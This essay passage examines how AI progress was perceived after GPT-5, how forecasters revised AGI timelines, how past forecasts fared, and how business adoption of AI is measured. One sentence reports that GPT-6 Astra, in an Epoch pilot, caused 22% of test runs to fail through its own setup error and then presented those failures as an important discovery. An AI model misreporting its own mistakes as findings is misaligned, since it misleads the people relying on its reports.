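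The gaps between leading models are still small. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Someone who only compared these two models would have seen a near-tie and missed that AI finished the hardest tier of FrontierMath that same month.

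Version names caused some of the confusion. Both Obsolete and Transformer suggest that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which was a much bigger advance over its predecessors than the model released as GPT-5 in August 2025. The models' capabilities would have been the same, but people would have associated "GPT-5" with a breakthrough and seen the August model as a routine update, so press coverage would probably have been different.

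Tests on which models already score near the maximum also hide progress. On GPT-5's curve, doubling the time horizon would raise its success rate from 89% to 94% on ten-minute tasks and from 26% to 39% on eight-hour tasks. Everyday questions are such a test for a new model, since the old model answered most of them correctly. Obsolete adds that the largest recent gains were in programming and advanced maths, where most people can't tell a good answer from an excellent one.

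Many people had also never used the best models. Before GPT-5, reasoning models were mostly for paying customers. Altman wrote after the launch that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the standard paid plan had been using one on a given day. Most of the public therefore judged AI by GPT-4o or something similar. GPT-5's router was supposed to fix this by sending hard questions to a stronger model, but it failed on the first day.

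People also tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". People considered chess a supreme test of the mind until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and many then decided it was only calculation. By 2025 ChatGPT could search the internet, run programs, make pictures and hold a spoken conversation, none of which GPT-4 could do at its launch. Hardly anyone counted these abilities in GPT-5's favour.

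Changing the standard is sometimes right. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing but play chess, so people learned that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence. Researchers also have to write harder tests when systems score near the maximum on the old ones. The AI effect becomes a bias when someone forgets that the old test once seemed important. A simple safeguard is to write down in advance which result would be impressive, and to still count it as impressive once a system achieves it. Nobody has measured how much the AI effect contributed to the reaction to GPT-5, and the small gap between GPT-5 and its newest rivals could by itself explain much of that reaction.

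### What the critics got right

The critics of GPT-5 were right that OpenAI had oversold it and that it was not a leap beyond its competitors. The people who had expected the fastest progress had the most reason to be disappointed, because results that fit the long-run trend still fell short of their much steeper forecasts. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by about then. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before but came without any very large jump, despite much bigger training runs. One reader of *tdko's Shortform* noted that the scenario *AI 2027* had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench by the end of that month, when the best score was about 75%.

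Doubts about AI's usefulness were also reasonable for the models of the time, but they were out of date within a year. In a METR trial, early-2025 models slowed down experienced programmers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that newer models speed them up. METR can no longer say by how much, because some programmers now refuse to take part or withhold the tasks they expect AI to help with most.

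Some weaknesses have lasted longer. Models still sometimes guess when they don't know an answer, and they remain weak at work that requires judgement. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the kind of work Epoch's staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, still fell short of the standard. Epoch had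 dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the October tests because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time.

METR found a similar gap in its latest update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, said he was not surprised. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

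Models are improving even at judgement. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast judgement is improving or when it might catch up with coding and maths.

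## Whether capability forecasts follow the mood

In 2025 several well-known forecasters pushed back their dates for human-level AI, and in 2026 they brought them forward again. People who followed the mood would have done much the same, but the evidence changed too. The same result can disappoint one forecaster and encourage another, so to tell whether a forecast followed the mood or the evidence, we have to compare what that forecaster expected with what happened, and then look at how far the forecast moved.

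### Predictions in earlier booms and winters

Historical predictions show little sign that researchers put human-level AI much further away during slumps than during booms, as they would have if their forecasts followed the mood. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when such AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates resembled both those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. A forecast that is always about 20 years away follows neither the evidence nor the booms and slumps.

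AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a second analysis of the same collection, finds that six predictions from before 1980 probably gave shorter times than later ones. All six were public statements, and they seem to fit the early enthusiasm for AI. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie of Edinburgh surveyed 63 researchers privately. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that these researchers were more pessimistic than the six public predictions, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The comparison is rough because Michie's questionnaire had no options between 20 and 50 years, but his survey covers about ten times as many people.

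AI Impacts also found that people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. If the mood affects whose predictions are published, forecasts could appear to follow it even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 20 of a field's 100 researchers always expect human-level AI within 20 years and the other 80 never do. In a boom, journalists and publishers feature 15 of the optimists and five of the others, so 75% of published predictions are optimistic. In a slump, they feature only three optimists and the same five others, so the share falls to 38%. Surveying the same people each time avoids this problem.

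Wishful thinking may also bias forecasts. *AI timeline predictions*, a forum discussion of the collection, examines whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. If they did, older people would predict shorter times to AI. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted time ($r = -0.017$).

### Revisions from 2023 to 2026

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The group's previous survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), had put that date at about 2060 a year earlier. The 2022 survey repeated one from 2016 with almost identical questions, and the date had barely changed in those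 six years.

Language models improved enormously between 2016 and 2022, but the forecast date for machines doing every task didn't move much. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the survey after ChatGPT's release. Mood is a plausible explanation for this timing, since many researchers may have reacted to how visible the progress had become. But GPT-4 also came out between the surveys and was real evidence of progress. The wording of the question mattered more than either. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, but their answers differ by 69 years, about five times the size of the revision.

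Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, can revise their forecasts at any time. One question there is about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a set of varied tests, including a video game and school maths. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast date moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. The question was still open in July 2026, when the forecast was September 2027. It may have stayed open partly because companies gain little from putting one system through these tests. The forecast for fully general AI moved from April 2033, in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, to November 2030 by July.

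The AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has the most detailed record. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. Each forecast is a median date for AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning the forecaster gave even odds that AGI would arrive by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland define AGI as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. The table combines their forecasts with the other revisions and marks the two slumps in mood.

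| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines better at every task | 2060 to 2047 |
| January 2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2050 to 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2038 to 2035 |
| December 2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 to 2032 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 to 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2032 to 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 to 2033 |
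| *August 2025* | *GPT-5 disappoints* | | |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 to end of 2029 |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | AI research fully automated by start of 2029 | 25% to 15% |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2030 to December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI replaces a company's programmers | Late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| February to July 2026 | Metaculus | General AI | April 2033 to November 2030 |
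| *Autumn 2026* | *AI shares fall* | | |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI better than the best AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 to likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 to about 2028 |

The two AI Futures forecasters began to push their dates back before GPT-5 came out. Kokotajlo pushed his back in February 2025, mainly because of an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. He said he probably found the argument convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". His remark is the clearest evidence that the scaling-wall episode affected a forecast. Lifland pushed his dates back in July, after correcting errors in the group's model and learning of METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down.

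In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both brought their dates for automated programming forward by about a year and a half (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Time horizons were doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5 months as they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would have to be to replace a company's programmers. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original dates, says the two had "snapped back".

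Newspapers made the change in early 2026 look larger than it was. Several reported that the group had abandoned a prediction of AGI in 2027, but 2027 was the year the group had thought most likely, and the newspapers compared it with new median dates. When a forecast includes a long tail of late dates, the median comes after the most likely year, so switching from one to the other looks like a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

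The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have affected society by 2040, where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 people in these two groups who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, so most forecasters evidently don't change their answers much. But the panel did not answer this question in late 2025, so the surveys could have missed a temporary dip after GPT-5.

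### The revisions of November 2026

On November 5, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, METR published its estimate of how much faster AI was improving at Anthropic. Five days later, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply. Every forecaster behind the update now thought AI better than the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article on experts' shorter forecasts, appeared later that month. Sentinel, another forecasting group, had brought its date for superhuman AI forward by about three years. The article gives the same reason for concern, which is that AI is speeding up research and this could create a runaway loop.

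Investors and forecasters therefore moved in opposite directions. If forecasts followed the stock market, these timelines would have lengthened. Forecasts may still have followed the mood among AI researchers, though. Forecasters talk mostly to these researchers, who may have been growing more excited while fund managers grew more nervous.

Lifland and colleagues named METR's estimate as their most important evidence. *Former OpenAI researcher changes position* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, describes how METR reached it after an 11-week investigation. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into one score, which had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The speed-up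 due to AI is then

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7.$$

The group's own model, from less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. A result that unexpected could justify a large revision. To check how large, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but discarded every simulated future in which AI was not speeding up research by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the remaining futures, the median date for AI better than the best researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. "Likely in 2027" is within this range, so the group's forecast did not go beyond what its methods supported.

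The revision still depends on METR's estimate. METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. If the true factor is 1.1, AI's 80% share comes to a speed-up of only 1.08, which would have surprised almost no one. Another weakness is that the discarding method relies on the most extreme 4% of the model's futures, and an outcome that unlikely may mean the model itself is wrong. The paper acknowledges this and discusses several possible faults, without reaching a firm conclusion.

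### Comparing a revision with the surprise

The reactions to GPT-5 are a better test of whether forecasts follow the mood, because press coverage was gloomy while measured capability stayed on trend. Ryan Greenblatt's revision is the easiest to check because it is stated in probabilities. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. Two weeks after GPT-5's launch, Greenblatt had lowered that estimate to 15%.

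To see how much evidence this requires, divide the new odds by the old ones:

$$\frac{0.15/0.85}{0.25/0.75} \approx 0.53.$$

The year's results would have to be about half as likely in a world where AI research is automated by 2029 as in one where it isn't. Greenblatt had found the arguments for a jump to eight-hour time horizons by August fairly convincing, but the jump didn't happen.

Suppose that, in January, a forecaster in this position gives such a jump a 55% chance if automation will happen by 2029 and a 15% chance if it won't. The overall chance of a jump is $0.25 \times 0.55 + 0.75 \times 0.15 = 25\%$. When August comes without one, Bayes' rule gives

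$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.45}{0.25 \times 0.45 + 0.75 \times 0.85} = 0.15,$$

which is exactly Greenblatt's new figure. If the jump had happened, the same assumptions would have raised the forecast to 55%. The fall to 15% is therefore reasonable for someone who would have risen to 55% in the other case. These assumptions are invented, but they aren't strange ones for someone who found the arguments fairly convincing.

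A fall to 5% would have been much harder to defend. The forecasts after a jump and after no jump, weighted by the chance of each, must average to the original 25%. If a jump had a 25% chance and seeing no jump lowered the forecast to 5%, a jump would have had to raise it to 85%. Few people would have raised it that much because of one good year on software tasks. Forecasters could make this test much easier by writing down in advance how they would respond to each result.

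Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of automation by 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, which also suggests that he was responding to the evidence. A slower year than hoped makes very early dates less likely but has less effect on later ones. General gloom about AI would probably have lowered his estimates for early and later dates by similar amounts.

Kokotajlo's revision that month is less clear. He moved his median from mid-2028 to the end of 2029, a delay of 18 months. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), progress that autumn was about a month behind the scenario. If four months of predicted progress had taken five, AI was moving at 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 39 months from April 2025 to mid-2028 become 49, a delay of ten months. On this simple calculation, his revision was almost twice as large as the slower pace implied.

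But estimates of the pace varied. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at 65% of the expected pace, which would justify a delay of 21 months. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%, which would justify a delay of 13 months. So Kokotajlo may have overreacted by up to eight months, or not at all. By January 2026 his median had moved another year, to December 2030, which was later than even the 65% figure would justify, although the group had built a new model by then.

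A forecaster who had expected horizons to keep doubling every seven months should have moved their dates earlier in August 2025, because horizons had been doubling faster than that. Evidence should therefore have brought early and late forecasts closer together, whereas a gloomy mood would have made them all later. FutureSearch had been the most cautious of the forecasters who worked on *AI 2027*, with a date of 2032 for AI that outperforms the best programmers. The others moved towards that date during 2025, while FutureSearch stayed at 2032 until its next update in April 2026, when it moved to 2031. One group is a small sample, but this is what we would expect if evidence caused most of the movement.

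A forecast that shifts and then shifts back is also weak evidence that forecasts follow the mood. Readers discussing *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* online noticed that a forecaster who had lengthened their timelines after GPT-5, apparently Greenblatt, now seemed to expect faster progress than they did at the start of 2025. A forecast that fell from 25% to 15% and then returned to 25% would easily pass Augenblick and Rabin's test of rational updating.

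### How past forecasts turned out

If hype drives forecasts, they should turn out too optimistic. Around the end of 2024, soon after the scaling-wall reports, the AI Digest newsletter asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of the 421 people who answered.

| Subject | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
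|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine learning; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

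The benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecast was nearly exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Some forecasters underestimated the Cybench score because they thought companies would not want to publish high scores on a test of hacking. If talk of AI progress slowing down had made these forecasters pessimistic, they would have predicted much smaller gains, but o3 appeared while the survey was open and may have made some of them more optimistic.

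They made larger errors about the world outside the tests, and not all in the same direction. Revenue was almost double the median forecast. An outdated starting figure explains some of this, but a forecast that revenue would triple from the correct $6.4 billion would still have been only $19.2 billion. Public concern rose much less than they expected. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and it did.

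Later forecasts of capability were far too low. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares results with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% was again well above average, and AI reached 53% a year before the deadline.

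The panel's FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than the one the AI Digest's readers made eight months earlier, which was almost exactly right. The gloom after GPT-5 may not explain the difference, because the two groups were made up of different people. Half the readers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while in 2026 the panel's median expert still expected AGI only around 2050, if it came this century.

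The panel was also too cautious when the mood was better. In spring 2026 its experts expected the time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, the old long-run rate. At the recent rate of one every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. Todd admits to making a similar mistake in early 2025 by choosing forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one. In both cases the forecasters responded too slowly to a long run of strong results, which is the opposite of chasing hype.

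The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

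Todd had already argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to emphasise underestimates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead follows the loudest public claims. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as "agents" that year. Five claims chosen because they were loud are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they fit Todd's finding that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

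When forecasters have been wrong about benchmarks, they have therefore mostly underestimated progress, except for those who expected it to be extremely fast. On real-world effects, forecasters underestimated revenue, while prominent executives overestimated how soon AI would change people's jobs. Most of the panel correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

The grading of *AI 2027* shows how quickly such verdicts can change. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts points out that in early 2026, by the authors' own estimate, AI was giving researchers only 17% of the speed-up the scenario had predicted, and that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected things like benchmarks and data centres. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. By November, if METR is right, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

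### Shared friends and shared benchmarks

Many of these forecasters know one another, so they could all be wrong together. Lifland changed his forecast by three years in mid-2024, which he attributes partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after a conversation with Greenblatt. It is sensible to listen to someone who has studied the question, but two people who have read the same test results don't have twice as much evidence as one.

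A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $n$ forecasters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average forecast is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.6, a hundred forecasters are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high among the AI Digest's readers, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The November revisions by Sentinel and the AI Futures Project may not be independent either.

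A shared culture can't explain all the results, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes academics, superforecasters and members of the public, and all three groups set their FrontierMath forecasts too low. Among the AI Digest's readers, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as the rest.

Benchmarks are a more serious problem, because their results can mislead even a forecaster who responds to them perfectly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains a large error of this kind. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks with easily checked results to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, it was a third to a half as long as on METR's. So the same model could have horizons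 that differ by a factor of 40 to 60, depending on the work. Even without any change of mood, a forecast based on METR's figure alone would be too low for some purposes and too high for others.

This affects the November revisions, because most of the tests behind METR's estimate have clear goals and easily checked answers. Lifland and colleagues tried two methods that rely less on benchmarks. One extrapolates how much faster AI company staff say AI makes them, and gives a date of mid-2028. The other extrapolates the share of its research work that Anthropic reports having automated, and gives late 2027. Both depend on what an AI company or its staff say about their own progress, so the mood inside the company can affect them more than it affects test results.

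## How failed pilots and demonstrations affect adoption forecasts

Adoption forecasts predict how many companies and people will use AI and when. When a company tries an AI system and gives up on it, how much those forecasts should change depends on why the trial failed. A newer model might succeed if the first one couldn't do the work, but a better model may not help much if the trial failed because nobody could connect a capable model to the company's records.

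### Why adoption lags capability

Integrating a model with a company's existing software and data is often harder than choosing the model. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes a law firm that spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. One of its lawyers kept using ChatGPT for first drafts because its answers were better, although the tool's supplier claimed to use the same underlying technology. But she wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it didn't retain her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

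Reliability matters more in daily work than in a demonstration. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, gets each step right 98% of the time. It will complete $0.98^{20} = 67\%$ of 20-step jobs without a mistake. If the staff can't tell which jobs went wrong, they have to check all of them, which may take as long as doing the work themselves. At 99.5% per step, the agent completes 90% of the jobs correctly. A small improvement can therefore make a useless agent useful, and the results of a pilot that ends just before the improvement won't show that it is coming.

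Companies can also adopt AI too fast. The payments company Klarna relied heavily on AI to cut customer service costs, but in 2025 its chief executive admitted that this had gone too far and announced plans to hire people again, as Stringham recounts.

Cost is a newer obstacle to adoption. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which one in five respondents said that running costs had made their organisation limit its use of AI. The price of processing a given amount of text has fallen, but agents process so much more text that bills have grown. Regulation slows adoption further in some industries. For example, a bank has to be sure that a supplier won't mix its clients' data with anyone else's, and a driverless taxi needs a permit.

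Reorganisation usually takes longest. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with a large electric one. They benefited much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the McKinsey survey, thinks the main limit on AI is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

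### The S-curve and the J-curve

Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped diffusion curve. In 1957 Zvi Griliches fitted one to the spread of hybrid corn across American farms. If $A(t)$ is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology by year $t$, the standard version is

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt. The constant $r$ is the speed, and $t_0$ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth starts slowly because there are few users for others to copy, and slows again once few people are left to persuade. The formula can also be written as

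$$\ln\frac{A}{K-A} = r(t-t_0),$$

so the quantity on the left rises by the same amount, $r$, every year. This makes it possible to compare the pace of adoption in groups that started at different levels.

The productivity J-curve is a fall and later rise in a company's measured productivity after it adopts a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who named it, attribute the fall to the time and money the company puts into training, new procedures and better data, which statistics mostly don't count as output. Productivity rises when these investments begin to increase output.

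Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them work on reorganising the company around AI, so output falls to 90 units a year. From the third year, all 100 are back at their old jobs and produce 115 units a year. The company loses 20 units in the first two years and gains 15 a year afterwards, so it breaks even a third of the way through the fourth year. Anyone who evaluated the project after six months would have recorded a 10% drop in output.

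The J-curve is also a convenient excuse for a useless technology, which produces the same early loss. To distinguish a useful technology from a useless one, an investigator could check whether the companies that adopted it first are now doing better than those that adopted it last.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In autumn 2023, 3.8% were using AI to produce goods or services, according to the bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). The share rose to 5.4% in early 2024 and then slipped.

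In August 2024 The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, reported that the proportion of companies using AI had fallen to 5.1%, and that about the same proportion intended to use it in the coming months. Share prices of leading AI companies had fallen 10% in a month. The Economist estimated that most technologies that enter the hype cycle's trough never recover, and suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the cycle.

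The dip amounted to three businesses in a thousand, and adoption sped up at about the time the article appeared. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the Bureau's figures and found that annual growth increased from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points around August 25, 2024. Poleg used the same figures to estimate where the lines met, so the exact date means little, but the share of businesses using AI had clearly risen a lot by the following autumn.

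| Date | Question asked about AI | Businesses using it |
|---|---|---:|
| Autumn 2023 | Use in producing goods or services | 3.8% |
| Early 2024 | Same | 5.4% |
| August 2024 | Same | 5.1% |
| September 2025 | Same | 10% |
| November 2025 | Use in any business function | 17.3% |
| May 2026 | Same | 19.8% |
| Late 2026 | Same | 25.0% |

The Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025. The old wording left out companies that used AI only for accounting or marketing. EIG, an American think tank, gives the figures from before and after the change, and Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against reading the jump between them as growth.

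The share rose by 19.9 points between August 2024 and late 2026. At 4.4 points a year, real growth would have added about 0.7 points in the two months around the change in wording, so the new wording accounts for about 6.6 points, or a third of the rise. It also makes later growth look larger, because it counts users whom the old question would have missed. After allowing for real growth, the new question counts about 1.6 times as many users as the old one. If that ratio has held, the old question would now give about 15%, and adoption has roughly tripled, rather than quintupled, since The Economist's article.

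Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, notes that the latest adoption figure is 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. So in the year that Gartner put AI in the trough of disillusionment, companies underestimated how many of them would soon be using it.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the largest size category, 37% used AI. Most American businesses are very small, so the share of people who work for a company that uses AI is probably well above a quarter.

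These figures can't yet show where adoption will level off. Suppose the share follows an S-curve from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25% a year later. If every business eventually uses AI, the curve gives 35% in late 2027 and 46% in late 2028. If adoption levels off at 40%, it gives 31% and 36%. The forecasts for late 2027 are close, even though in one case every business eventually uses AI and in the other most never do.

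### Rising use and flat profits

More organisations are expanding their use of AI, but the share reporting an effect on profit has not grown. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 39% of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found 37%, which they treat as no change. Yet the share of organisations expanding AI across the business grew from 38% to 44%. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of agents grew from 27% to 40%, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

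According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey had 1,719 responses from 97 countries, more than a third of them from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Its respondents are therefore a very different group from the Census Bureau's. The question about profit is also crude, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant was also flat, at about 6%, so it is unlikely that large gains were building up unnoticed.

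The J-curve could explain the flat figure, since companies that have just expanded their use of AI would still be paying for the change. So could competition, if companies pass their savings on to customers. Or the gains may be smaller than employees think. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but people are poor judges of this. The programmers in METR's trial, for example, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

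Tinkoff and colleagues favour reorganisation as the answer. Nearly three quarters of the 92 organisations with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But 92 is a small sample, and well-run companies may be better at both redesign and profit. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on reorganisation.

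The respondents had underestimated how widely their organisations would use AI, but they expected it to change employment much faster than it did. In 2025, 32% thought it would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has still risen to 39%.

### The 95% failure figure

On August 18, 2025, eleven days after the GPT-5 launch, Fortune (2025) reported that only about 5% of companies' AI pilots were quickly increasing revenue and that most of the others had stalled. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally and colleagues wrote for NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Other outlets soon reported that 95% of AI pilots fail.

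Challapally and colleagues reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. The 95% without a tool in successful use therefore included the 80% that had never run a pilot. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, points out that among organisations that did run a pilot, the success rate was 25% (5 out of 20).

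Newspapers are only partly to blame, because Challapally and colleagues themselves call the result a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complains that Challapally and colleagues never show where the number comes from. The number does follow from one of their charts, but the chart doesn't support the headlines.

General-purpose chatbots did much better. Half of the organisations had tried them and 40% had put them into use, so 80% of those that tried them went on to use them. Employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used their own AI tools for work, often without permission. Challapally and colleagues played down these results because they thought the tools mainly helped individuals and had little effect on profits.

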